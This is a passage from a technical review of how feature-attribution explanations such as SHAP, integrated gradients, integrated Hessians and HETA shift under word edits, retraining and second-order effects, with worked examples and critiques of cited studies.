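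RoBERTa's predicted label never changed, which is surprising because a sentiment classifier's label should change at least occasionally when an edit deletes "not" or the only negative adjective in a sentence. One possible explanation is that the encoders were not trained for these tasks. The paper lists them as BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, which are general-purpose models, and does not describe fine-tuning them or report their accuracy. An untrained classification layer added to such a model has random weights and tends to give nearly the same probabilities for every text. The label would then almost never change, while the importance scores would be tiny and their order largely arbitrary.

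This is a conjecture, and the paper may have left out a routine step. The accuracy figures would settle the question, and they are the most important of the missing details. Without them, readers can't be sure that the encoders' flip rates apply to the classifiers companies use.

### Why synonyms seem to do so little

In the studies that searched for damaging synonyms, even random edits noticeably changed the explanations, with rank correlations of about 0.80 in the tests by Sinha and colleagues. A ranking can change that much and keep the same top word, so this result does not directly contradict the flip rate of 0.03. That rate is still surprisingly low for edits that replace up to a fifth of a text.

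Part of the difference may come from the measures. If the program compares word positions, replacing the top word with a synonym that also ranks first does not count as a change. Measures that compare spellings do count it, which is why some of them showed far fewer successful attacks once they gave credit for synonyms.

That can't explain the result for back-translation. Translating a long review into German and back usually changes the number of words, so comparing positions should produce many flips. Matching the words would also be difficult, because the two versions would not correspond word for word. Either way, the flip rate should be well above 0.03.

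Perhaps many of the edits changed very little. The synonym program skips words for which WordNet offers no suitable replacement, and a translation system may return a short, plain sentence unchanged. The similar rates for encoders and decoders fit this explanation, since a model's stability makes no difference if the text stays the same. But translating a 230-word review into another language and back would rarely leave it unchanged, and the paper does not report how many texts the edits altered, so the low rate for paraphrases remains unexplained.

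Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, offer weak evidence that random synonyms affect explanations. They gave each word a 20% chance of replacement by a WordNet synonym and explained the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with SHAP. For BERT and RoBERTa, their stability score fell by 9–14%. However, this can't be converted into a flip rate, because the score measures how similar the explanations are for *different* texts with the same label, not for a text and its own paraphrase. On BERT's SST-2 test set, the score was only 0.11 before any edit, which is unsurprising for pairs of unrelated reviews.

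### The advice to companies

Zhang and colleagues recommend a 70-billion-parameter decoder for audits and compliance, one with 7 or 8 billion parameters for customer-facing services, and encoders only where the explanation is for information. They put the cost of the largest decoder at 636 times that of BERT, and the cost of the smaller ones at 64 times. These multiples are ratios of parameter counts (70 billion divided by 110 million is 636), not measurements of time or price.

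The paper also reports that auditors objected to encoder explanations in Workday's own personnel and finance applications because correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag. This would be valuable evidence of harm outside the laboratory if it were documented, but the paper gives no example, date or number of cases, and no document from the auditors. Workday also sells to the kinds of department the paper advises, so companies have reason to want an independent replication before paying for a much larger model on this basis.

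### Other tests of language models

Few other researchers have counted flips in large language models, but some have measured how explanations respond to similar changes. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long, irrelevant text and asked a model for the password. Using only the cases in which the model answered correctly, they calculated the share of total importance that went to the relevant parts of the prompt, which were the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question.

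With Llama-2-7B, the best existing explanation method gave the relevant parts 21.15% of the total importance in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 6.62% in one of 4,000. Most of this drop occurred because the relevant parts stayed at about 75 tokens while the irrelevant text grew more than fourfold. At both lengths, the average relevant token scored three to four times as much as the average irrelevant one, so the top word may not have changed.

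Gradient importance did much worse. The share it gave the relevant parts fell from 12.20% to 1.68%, slightly below the 1.88% they would get if every token had the same score. So adding irrelevant text removed any ability this method had to pick out the password, although the model could still find it. The result was less extreme for a newer model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. For that model, gradient importance gave the relevant parts 1.45% in a 10,000-token prompt, compared with 0.82% for equal scores.

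Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, tested paraphrases of whole conversations. They trained a model to find the user messages, and the passages within them, that led a chatbot to give an unsafe answer. To label the training data, they replaced messages and passages with neutral text and checked whether the chatbot's behaviour became safer. After they paraphrased the users' messages, the F1 score for picking the right messages fell from 61.9 to 46.9, while the score for passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0.

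A paraphrase can't change a message's position in the conversation, so this result avoids the matching problem in the Workday experiment. It suggests that rewording affects which message is highlighted more than it affects which words are highlighted within a message. But the explanations come from a model trained to produce them, not from deleting words or computing gradients. The F1 score also compares each explanation with fixed labels, so it would stay the same if the highlighting moved from one wrong message to another.

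*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) also shows examples in which small changes of wording or focus noticeably shifted the importance scores for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older commercial model from OpenAI. Some of those edits changed what the prompt asked for, so the explanation should have changed too. Pramanik and colleagues made a more controlled change, turning active sentences into passive ones, but they used it to compare explanation methods, not to estimate how often users would see a different word highlighted.

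## Whether the explanation or the model is at fault

The highlighted words often change while the predicted label stays the same, and researchers disagree about what that means. Some take the change as proof that the explanation is bad. Ghorbani and colleagues reply that the explanation can be right both times and that the network is the fragile part. Feng and colleagues argue that people misread a heatmap when they treat it as a sum of separate contributions. Each view fits only some cases.

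### The case against a shifting explanation

The case for blaming the explanation rests on the prediction assumption, described in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). It holds that a model gives similar outputs for two similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. An explanation is meant to represent that reasoning, so similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. If a method gives them different explanations, at least one must misdescribe the model.

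Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption behind other researchers' tests, and they leave open whether it is true. They also note that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. One bad pair of inputs disproves faithfulness, but proving it would require checking a vast number of pairs.

There is also a practical case that does not depend on the assumption. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that people tend to suppose an explanation of one input also holds for others that look the same to them. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a heatmap of a scan to decide where to take a biopsy. If a nearly identical scan gets the same diagnosis but a different highlighted region, the doctor no longer knows which region to biopsy. Heatmaps that shift in this way are less useful, but they are not necessarily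 wrong.

### Correct at both inputs

A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change at one input. After an edit, the gradient measures the response at a different input. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore say that both heatmaps are correct. They blame the network, whose gradient can change direction sharply between nearby inputs.

For plain gradients this is true by definition, but it is a narrow kind of correctness. Consider the function

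$$f = x + y + 0.01\sin(300x)$$

The slope along $y$ is always 1. The slope along $x$ is 4 at $x = 0$ and about −2 at $x = 0.01$, so $x$ changes from the strongest positive influence to a negative one. Yet raising $x$ by 1 always adds between 0.98 and 1.02 to the output. Both slopes along $x$ are correct, but neither describes the effect of a noticeable change in $x$. This matters for text because no edit to a word is tiny.

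The network does not account for all of the sensitivity, either. In the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, integrated gradients were harder to change than plain gradients on the same network, and LIME's explanations vary even when the text stays the same. Subhash and colleagues therefore separate the model's sensitivity from the explanation's. If a model's output changes quickly, a faithful explanation may have to change quickly too, but an explanation can also change faster than the model's output.

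### Two interchangeable words

Sometimes neither the explanation nor the model is wrong. Suppose a sentiment model's confidence in "positive" is 0.95 if a review contains "superb", "wonderful" or both, and 0.50 if it contains neither. No other word affects the confidence. In a review with both words, deleting either one leaves the confidence at 0.95, so leave-one-out importance gives each word zero. If "superb" is deleted first, deleting "wonderful" lowers the confidence to 0.50, so "wonderful" then scores 0.45.

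The two texts differ by one word and the output is 0.95 for both, so by the prediction assumption leave-one-out is unfaithful. But every score is exactly right, because the prediction depended on "wonderful" only after "superb" was removed. Only the heatmap for the full review is misleading. A reader would conclude from it that neither word mattered, although together they account for all of the confidence above 0.50.

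In this example, "reasoning" could mean the rule the model applies or the role each word plays under that rule. The model applies the same rule to both texts, that either word is enough, but "wonderful" plays a different role in each. A heatmap describes the words' roles, so it can change while the rule stays the same.

A different method can reduce this shift but not eliminate it. SHAP would give the two words 0.225 each in the full review, then give "wonderful" 0.45 once the other word is removed. Any method must double the score like this if it treats the two words equally and its scores add up to their joint effect of 0.45. SHAP's first heatmap is still much better, because a reader who sees both words highlighted will not be surprised when the remaining one matters.

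The same reasoning applies to the QuickBooks question, where the leave-one-out scores for "advertisement" were accurate both before and after the deletion. If something was wrong, it was either the model's behaviour or the reader's expectation that the scores would stay the same after the deletion.

### Reading a heatmap as a sum

Feng and colleagues say that a heatmap suggests the model bases its prediction on a weighted combination of words, as a linear model does. In the invented film review, where "slow" scores 0.30 and "painfully" 0.24, a reader might expect deleting both to lower the confidence by 0.54. If the model combines words nonlinearly, the actual fall could be much larger or smaller. Jacovi and Goldberg list, but do not endorse, another assumption behind work on heatmaps, which is that words contribute independently.

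Feng and colleagues make an exception for models that take a weighted sum, and give the deep averaging network as an example. This exception is doubtful because the network averages the embeddings of all the words but then passes the average through further nonlinear layers, so the words can interact.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, offer a way to measure how badly the additive reading fails. They add up the scores to predict the effect of a change to the input, compare the prediction with the actual effect, and average the squared error over many changes:

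$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{I}}\left(\Big(\mathbf{I}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi} - \big(f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{I})\big)\Big)^2\right)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ is the list of scores and $\mathbf{I}$ is what the change subtracts from the input. For the review with "superb" and "wonderful", let each word count as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let the three possible deletions ("superb", "wonderful" or both) have equal weight.

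| Scores for the two words | Predicted fall, one deleted | Predicted fall, both deleted | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (leave-one-out) | 0 | 0 | 0.068 |
| 0.225 and 0.225 (SHAP) | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.034 |
| 0.15 and 0.15 (lowest possible) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.023 |
| *Actual fall* | 0 | 0.45 | – |

No pair of scores correctly predicts the effects of all three deletions. Both scores must be zero to match the single deletions, but their sum then wrongly predicts that deleting both words has no effect. So Feng and colleagues are right about this case, because any heatmap of the review will mislead someone who adds up the scores.

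The explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on which changes one counts. Yeh and colleagues prove that leave-one-out is best for removing single features and the gradient is best for tiny changes to single features. The values that SHAP estimates are best for a particular weighting of all possible combinations. Two methods can therefore disagree about a text even when each is right about the changes it covers.

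If no heatmap can be right about every change, a single counterexample proves little. Jacovi and Goldberg raise this objection to arguing from counterexamples in general, citing the studies by Feng and colleagues and by Ghorbani and colleagues among their examples. An explanation simplifies the model, they argue, so it must be wrong somewhere, and a determined researcher will find where. They would rather measure *how* faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input. For shifting heatmaps, that means measuring how often they shift on ordinary texts and how much they mislead people when they do.

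### When the method is at fault

Some methods give different explanations even when the model's behaviour has not changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from pixel values between 0 and 1. They built a second network that takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel value. It has the same weights, but its first layer adds different constants (biases) that exactly cancel the subtraction. Both networks give the same output for every digit, so a reliable method should explain them identically.

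A linear model with two pixels shows how a method can fail. Suppose the bright pixel has a value of 1 and a weight of 2, and the dark pixel has a value of 0 and a weight of 3. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the bright pixel a score of 2 and the dark pixel a score of 0. Subtracting 1 from each pixel changes their values to 0 and −1. Raising the bias by 5 keeps the output the same, but the scores become 0 and −3, so all the importance moves from the bright pixel to the dark one.

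In the experiment, plain gradients gave identical heatmaps for both networks, while gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different ones. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline also gave identical heatmaps, because black shifts along with the other pixel values. But the heatmaps differed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a uniform shift. With another chosen pattern, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from statistics of the data, was the only method of this kind to pass every version of the test.

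Gradient importance for text has the same weakness, because it multiplies each word's gradient by its embedding. BERT adds a position embedding to every word embedding. If we add the same vector to every word embedding and subtract it from every position embedding, the sums and the predictions stay the same, but the scores change. Suppose "slow" has embedding (0.5, −0.2) and gradient (0.4, 0.1), for a score of 0.18, while "film" has embedding (0.3, 0.1) and gradient (0.2, 0.6), for a score of 0.12. Adding (0, 0.3) to both embeddings raises the scores to 0.21 and 0.30, so "film" now ranks above "slow". Leave-one-out cannot fail in this way if it actually deletes the words, because it uses only the model's outputs.

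A defender of integrated gradients could reply that a baseline of zero means black in the original images and white in the shifted ones, so the two explanations compare the digit with different things and the fault lies in the choice of baseline. Kindermans and colleagues partly accept this, but they note that a poor choice is harder to notice with text or audio, where nobody can check the result by looking for a recognizable object in it.

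The constant-shift test compares two networks that behave identically and shows that a score can depend on an arbitrary convention about how the input is encoded. That is a good reason to distrust the score, even if the heatmap never moves when someone changes a word. The test does not explain why highlights move after an edit, because an edit changes the text while the network stays the same.

### Why stability cannot be the only standard

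Yeh and colleagues point out that the most stable explanation is one that never changes. A program that always highlights the first word has a flip rate of zero for every model but gives no information about any of them. In the review with "superb" and "wonderful", the leave-one-out heatmap is blank, so it has the same infidelity as a program that gives every word zero.

A strict limit on how fast an explanation may change has a similar drawback, because it would also hold the explanation steady after small edits that change the prediction, such as deleting "not". Subhash and colleagues therefore recommend making explanations as stable as possible while keeping them faithful to the model. Stability should then decide only between methods that describe the model equally well.

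### Attempts to separate the method from the model

Two benchmarks for image explanations try to remove the model's share of the instability by restricting which inputs they compare. *Rethinking Robustness* argues that images that look alike to people may not be alike to the model. For one image, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel value changed the model's label in about half of the noisy copies, and noise of 0.06 changed it in 85%. The paper proposes Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), the average distance between an image's explanation and the explanations of similar images. An image counts as similar if it is close to the original and its score for the predicted class, before conversion to a probability, is within a set limit of the original's score. A separate generative network for each original image produces the comparison images.

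The paper tests eight explanation methods on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. For each dataset, it compares a well-trained model with one trained for only one or two passes through the data. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both models, but an older sensitivity measure changed its ranking. On the photographs, it placed integrated gradients last for the well-trained model and fourth for the other. The paper concludes that OSR reflects the method rather than the model.

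That conclusion is premature, because OSR compares raw scores, and Subhash and colleagues warn that the scores of different methods can have different ranges. A method with small scores would look robust on any model, which could also keep the order constant. The limit on the output is also loose. It was 5 in the examples shown, and a fall of 5 in the output score can lower a confidence of 0.999 to 0.87. The training formula, as printed, penalises differences *below* the limit, so it pushes the outputs apart.

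Another comparison in the paper tests faithfulness rather than stability. It measures the smallest change to the highlighted features alone that alters the prediction, following Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*. A small value means that the highlighted features matter to the model, but the value also depends on how easy the model is to fool.

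SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the second most robust method and the least faithful, while integrated gradients did poorly on robustness and better on faithfulness. This is the paper's most useful result, and it supports the objection to judging explanations by stability alone.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, use a simpler restriction, comparing two explanations only if the model's top label is the same for both images. They rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or added noise to about 70,000 images and tested four explanation methods on four networks. Without the restriction, up to 99% of the pairs in a test would have had different predictions. On average, the top label stayed the same 34.5% of the time after noise and 30.9% after rotation, but only 0.1% of the time after a sideways shift of 20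 pixels.

Such low rates reflect these models more than explanations in general. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar took networks trained on ImageNet and applied them to two other datasets without fine-tuning. For one of these datasets, they replaced the final layer with a new one, which presumably had random weights. Their reported rates are also inconsistent, since they say 63.3% of labels survived on ImageNet, but the highest rates they give for the five edits average only 41%. In the Workday experiment, keeping only the unchanged predictions hardly altered the flip rates. This filter is a sensible precaution, but its effect varies widely.

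Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image from a late layer of the network, was the most stable method on every dataset and network. The table gives the ImageNet results. The published rank correlations run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for unrelated heatmaps, so the table also shows them on the usual scale.

| Method | Rank correlation, as published | Rank correlation, usual scale | Top-100 Jaccard similarity |
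|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

On the usual scale, the other three methods' rankings before an edit were only weakly related to their rankings after it. A matching problem like the one deleted words cause may partly explain this. When an image is rotated by 15 degrees, a perfect heatmap should rotate with it, but Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe no step for rotating the heatmap back before the comparison.

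They find that the choice of explanation method affects stability more than the choice of network, which suggests that the network is not the main cause of instability. But Grad-CAM computes its scores on a coarse grid, typically 7 by 7, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. They suggest that this coarseness absorbs the effects of small edits. If so, Grad-CAM is stable partly because it has less detail to change, which makes it closer to the explanation that never changes. They acknowledge that a method can be perfectly stable and still consistently highlight irrelevant features.

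Even identical outputs would not show whether the explanation or the model is at fault. The model is 0.95 confident both with and without "superb", so OSR would count the accurate shift to "wonderful" against the method, and the same-label filter would allow it to be counted as instability. A more direct check is whether the effects of deletion changed along with the scores. In the function $f = 0.5y + 0.2z + a(z - y)$, raising $a$ from 0 to 0.3 lowers the gradient of $y$ from 0.5 to 0.2. Setting $y$ to zero lowers the output by 0.5 before that change and by 0.2 after it, so the new gradient reflects a real change in the model. If the effect had stayed at 0.5, the method would have been wrong.

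### Explanations of retrained models

An explanation can also change because someone has retrained the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is sometimes unavoidable. They study rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, not explanations of single predictions, and they consider features that are correlated with each other. They want a ranking with three properties:

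- *Faithful*: it places one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature more importance.
- *Stable*: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- *Complete*: it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

To prove this, suppose that one training run produces a credit model that relies more on income than on the ratio of debt to income, and another run produces a model that does the reverse. A complete ranking must place one of these features above the other, say income above the debt ratio. A stable ranking must then place income higher for both models. But a faithful ranking of the second model places the debt ratio higher, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. They also found that rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of the 77 public datasets they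 surveyed.

"Stable" means something different here than in work on edits. The theorem concerns one ranking for many models, and it does not limit how stable a single model's explanations can be when someone rewords a text. If the theorem were applied to inputs instead of models, it would rule out one faithful ranking for all texts, but nobody expects such a ranking when explanations are specific to each text.

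Redundant words are a source of both problems. If "superb" and "wonderful" always appeared together in the training reviews, one training run might produce a model that relies only on "superb", another a model that relies only on "wonderful", and a third a model that accepts either. All three would agree on every training review. Leave-one-out would give "superb" and "wonderful" scores of 0.45 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 0.45 for the second, and 0 and 0 for the third. Each heatmap would be accurate, but the heatmaps would differ only because the models treat texts with just one of the two words differently, and no such texts occurred in training.

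Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features that the data cannot separate. This gives a stable account of what the training procedure tends to learn. The average explains a particular decision poorly, because it could highlight "wonderful" even when the model that made the decision does not use the word.

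## Explanations that include second-order terms

No single set of word scores can fully describe two words that substitute for each other. An explanation could instead give a score to each pair of words, or use second derivatives to adjust the scores of single words. Pair scores contain information that a heatmap lacks, and readers can use them to see that the heatmap will shift. But they take far more computation, are harder to read, and can also shift after a harmless edit.

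### Integrated Hessians

Integrated gradients scores a word by averaging its gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the real input. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply this method to itself. The first application gives each word a score. That score depends on the whole input, so the second application can divide it among the words that produced it. For two different words $i$ and $j$, the result is

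$$\Gamma_{ij}(\mathbf{x}) = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha\beta(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

where $\mathbf{x}'$ is the baseline. The formula adds up the Hessian's entry for the two words over points between the baseline and the input. The weight is greatest a little over a third of the way from the baseline and falls to zero at the input itself. Each word also gets a self-score, $\Gamma_{ii}$, which has the same form plus an average of the word's own gradient.

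The scores for pairs of words form a symmetric square table, so each pair of different words appears twice. Each row adds up to the integrated gradients score for that row's word, and the whole table adds up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline.

Take the review in which either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough to raise the confidence from 0.50 to 0.95. Let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for the two words, and let the confidence be $0.50 + 0.45(a + b - ab)$. With both words absent as the baseline, the table for the full review is:

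| | superb | wonderful | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.3375 | −0.1125 | 0.225 |
| wonderful | −0.1125 | 0.3375 | 0.225 |

The row totals are the ordinary heatmap. A model in which each word separately adds 0.225 would have the same heatmap, but its pair scores would be zero. Deleting "superb" from that model's input would leave the score of "wonderful" at 0.225, whereas here the score doubles to 0.45. The negative pair score is the only sign of this difference in the explanation of the full review, so reporting it is an improvement in this case.

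The size of a pair score is harder to interpret than its sign. Janizek and colleagues describe the self-score as a word's main effect after subtracting its interactions, but "wonderful" has a self-score of 0.3375 and raises the confidence by 0.45 on its own. The problem is clearer for the product $f = x_1x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. Neither input has any effect without the other, yet each gets a self-score of 0.25. The two entries for the pair are also 0.25 each, so half of a purely joint effect appears as individual effects.

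Pair scores can also reveal effects that cancel. Janizek and colleagues trained a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. With both on, integrated gradients gives each feature a score of zero, just as it does with both off. Integrated Hessians gives each feature a self-score of 5.48 and the pair a score of −5.48. It detects this interaction by averaging along the path, whereas the Hessian at the input would miss it because the network's output is flat there.

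### "This movie was not bad"

Their main language example compares two sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT calls it positive with 98.2% confidence, while a smaller convolutional network calls it negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "bad" counts towards a negative label, but the pair "not" and "bad" has a positive score. This pair score shows that the model treats the two words as a negation, which a heatmap of five separate word scores cannot show. The convolutional network has mostly negative pair scores, including those for "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad".

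The colours exaggerate how much the second table, for the convolutional network, explains, because its scale runs only to about 0.0015, compared with 0.4 for DistilBERT. If both scales measure the same kind of output, the convolutional network's interactions are negligible, and the useful finding is that it has no strong interaction for "not bad".

In a second example, "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the adjectives can substitute for each other, as "superb" and "wonderful" can. DistilBERT's pair scores for these adjectives are positive, although each adjective makes the review more negative. Janizek and colleagues attribute this to saturation, since a fourth negative adjective adds little to the other three. A reader therefore has to compare the sign of a pair score with the signs of the two words. For two negative words, a positive pair score means that their effects overlap.

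### Pair scores can shift too

Suppose a review contains "superb", "wonderful" and "great", and any one of them is enough to raise the confidence to 0.95. The same kind of formula as before gives each pair of words a second-order score of −0.0625. Deleting "great" leaves the confidence at 0.95 but changes the remaining pair's score to −0.1125, nearly double its previous value.

A score for each group of three words would record this interaction. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) defines such scores by applying an attribution method three times, and shows that the scores of each order add up to those of the order below. But a fourth interchangeable word would cause the same problem, and even a 20-word text has 1,140 groups of three.

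Janizek and colleagues mainly tested whether their method finds the right interactions. They generated data from 20 known interactions among 10 features, added noise to the interactions that each method ranked highest, and retrained the network. The error grew faster with their method than with alternatives that need less computation, and about as fast as with two methods based on Shapley values. This is good evidence that their method can rank interactions in simulated data, but the test does not measure how much the ranking changes when someone edits a sentence.

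### When the Hessian leaves the gradient explanation unchanged

An explanation can also use second derivatives while still giving each feature one score. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) concluded that including them often changes the explanation very little when the model is confident.

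They explain a prediction by finding the change $\Delta$ to the input that would most increase the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the predicted label's probability. A penalty $\lambda$ keeps the change small. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the loss and $H$ its Hessian, the first-order and second-order explanations are

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\mathbf{g}, \qquad \Delta_2 = (2\lambda I - H)^{-1}\,\mathbf{g}$$

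where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Within one flat piece of a ReLU network, the score for each label is a linear function of the input and has no second derivative. The loss still curves, because the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities is nonlinear. Singla and colleagues show that its Hessian is exactly

$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^{T}\big)W^{T}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the list of label probabilities, $\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{p})$ is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each column of $W$ is the gradient of one label's score.

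Now suppose there are $c$ labels, the predicted one has probability $1-(c-1)\epsilon$, and each of the others has the same tiny probability $\epsilon$. The theorem is that as $c$ grows and $c\epsilon$ approaches zero, the Hessian approaches

$$H \approx \frac{\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^{T}}{\epsilon(c-1)}$$

Multiplying this matrix by any vector gives a multiple of $\mathbf{g}$, so the second-order explanation is parallel to the gradient. The two heatmaps look the same after scaling.

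The proof also shows how many labels count as "many". The part of the softmax matrix that the approximation drops is $\sqrt{c-2}/c$ times the size of the part it keeps, where $c$ is the number of labels. This ratio is 3% for 1,000 labels, 28% for ten, 33% for three and zero for two. A two-label model's probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so within a flat piece the Hessian is parallel to the gradient at any level of confidence.

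Singla and colleagues checked the result on 1,000 random ImageNet images with ResNet-50, a standard image network. They scaled the two explanations of each image to the same length and plotted the distance between them against the model's confidence. The explanations were nearly the same at high confidence and often very different at low confidence. The trend was similar in a related network that also contains sigmoid units, so it is not piecewise linear. Singla and colleagues conjecture that the second-order explanation is more faithful when confidence is low, but the experiment measured only how much the two explanations differ.

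The penalty may account for part of the agreement. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is set to $L/2 + 10$, where $L$ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the largest factor by which it stretches any direction. The matrix $2\lambda I - H$ therefore stretches every direction by a factor between 20 and $20 + L$. As confidence approaches 1, the Hessian shrinks towards zero and so does $L$. Once $L$ is far below 20, the second-order explanation nearly matches the gradient, regardless of which direction the Hessian stretches most. The theorem still holds, but agreement at very high confidence is weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

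Singla and colleagues also added a penalty that favours explanations with few highlighted pixels, to account for pixels that matter as a group. They compared the heatmaps visually and found them cleaner with the penalty. But in the first-order version, the calculation splits into a separate problem for each pixel, so the penalty only shrinks the gradients and sets the smallest to zero. The cleaner heatmaps from that version are therefore not evidence that interactions between pixels matter.

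### Why heatmaps shift at high confidence anyway

The theorem seems to conflict with the evidence from text. If the Hessian is parallel to the gradient, a tiny edit multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same factor and cannot reorder the heatmap. Yet swapping three words in the news item about Romania produced an explanation uncorrelated with the old one, while the confidence stayed at 0.97. RoBERTa's explanations also changed considerably on a task with only two labels, while its average confidence stayed at 0.98.

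The size of the edit explains most of the conflict. The theorem describes an infinitesimal neighbourhood in which $W$ stays fixed. Deleting or replacing a word changes the input enough to switch many ReLU units on or off, which moves it to a different flat piece with a different $W$.

Many language models also have no flat pieces. If the label scores $z_k$ themselves curve, the Hessian of the loss has a second part:

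$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^{T}\big)W^{T} + \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla^2 z_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the predicted label and 0 for the others. The LSTMs in the 2018 experiments multiply signals by gates, much as $a$ shifts the model's reliance between $y$ and $z$ in the function $0.5y + 0.2z + a(z-y)$. That kind of interaction belongs to the second part. High confidence does not remove it, because $p_k - y_k$ shrinks at the same rate as the gradient and the first part of the Hessian. The similar trend in the image network with sigmoid units suggests that the second part is sometimes small, but most of that network still consists of ReLUs.

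The number of labels explains much less. In sentiment classifiers with two labels, the first part of the Hessian is exactly parallel to the gradient, yet their heatmaps still shift. DrQA has many possible outputs because it chooses the start of an answer from all the positions in a paragraph. However, a few rival answers probably share most of the remaining probability, while the theorem assumes it is spread evenly. Of the three tasks Feng and colleagues studied, only SNLI, with three labels, clearly falls in the range where having few labels could matter.

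So the theorem is little reassurance about text. But it is a reason to expect little from adding the Hessian at a single input, because deleting a word causes large changes that that Hessian may not describe.

### Curvature in explanations of decoders

Pramanik and colleagues add second derivatives to explanations of why a decoder produced a particular next token. Their method, HETA, still gives each input token one score:

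$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is an attention share. It traces attention weights through the network to estimate how much of the signal at the prediction position came from token $i$. The shares add up to 1. $S_i$ measures curvature at token $i$. $I_i$ measures how much masking token $i$ changes the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Pramanik and colleagues set both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to 0.5. None of the components can be negative, so a token that made the output less likely can still get a high score.

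Writing out the full Hessian would be impossible. For 512 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, it has more than four trillion entries. HETA uses Hessian-vector products instead, which multiply the Hessian by a chosen list of numbers without ever building the table:

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big\lVert \Pi_i H\,(\Pi_i r_k)\big\rVert_1$$

Each $r_k$ is a random list of 1s and −1s. $\Pi_i$ keeps only the entries for token $i$ and sets the rest to zero, and the double bars add up absolute values. The inner $\Pi_i$ limits the change to token $i$. Multiplying by $H$ then gives the resulting change in the gradient at every token, and the outer $\Pi_i$ keeps only the change at token $i$.

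HETA discards the second derivatives between different words. These are the ones that change a heatmap, because they describe how a change to one word alters the importance of another. In the function $0.5y + 0.2z + a(z-y)$, each input's second derivative with respect to itself is zero, so HETA's curvature score would be zero for all three inputs, even though changing $a$ swaps the importance of $y$ and $z$. An appendix instead defines the score as a sum over the token's whole rows of the Hessian, which would give $a$ a score of 2 and $y$ and $z$ scores of 1 each. But the formula in the main text and the printed algorithm both use the narrower version. Keeping the cross-word terms would add almost no computation, since HETA already calculates them in the Hessian-vector product.

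Even with those terms, one curvature score per word could show only that a word interacts strongly, not which words it interacts with.

### HETA's stability tests

Pramanik and colleagues tested stability in two ways. They mainly used Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter decoder, on short stories with questions about why characters acted as they did. In one test, they added random noise to the embeddings and measured how much each token's score varied. In the other, they rewrote active sentences as passive ones, matched the corresponding tokens and calculated the rank correlation between the two explanations.

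| Version of HETA | Variation under noise | Rank correlation, active and passive |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.025 | 0.91 |
| Attention share only | 0.031 | 0.72 |
| Hessian only | 0.087 | 0.54 |
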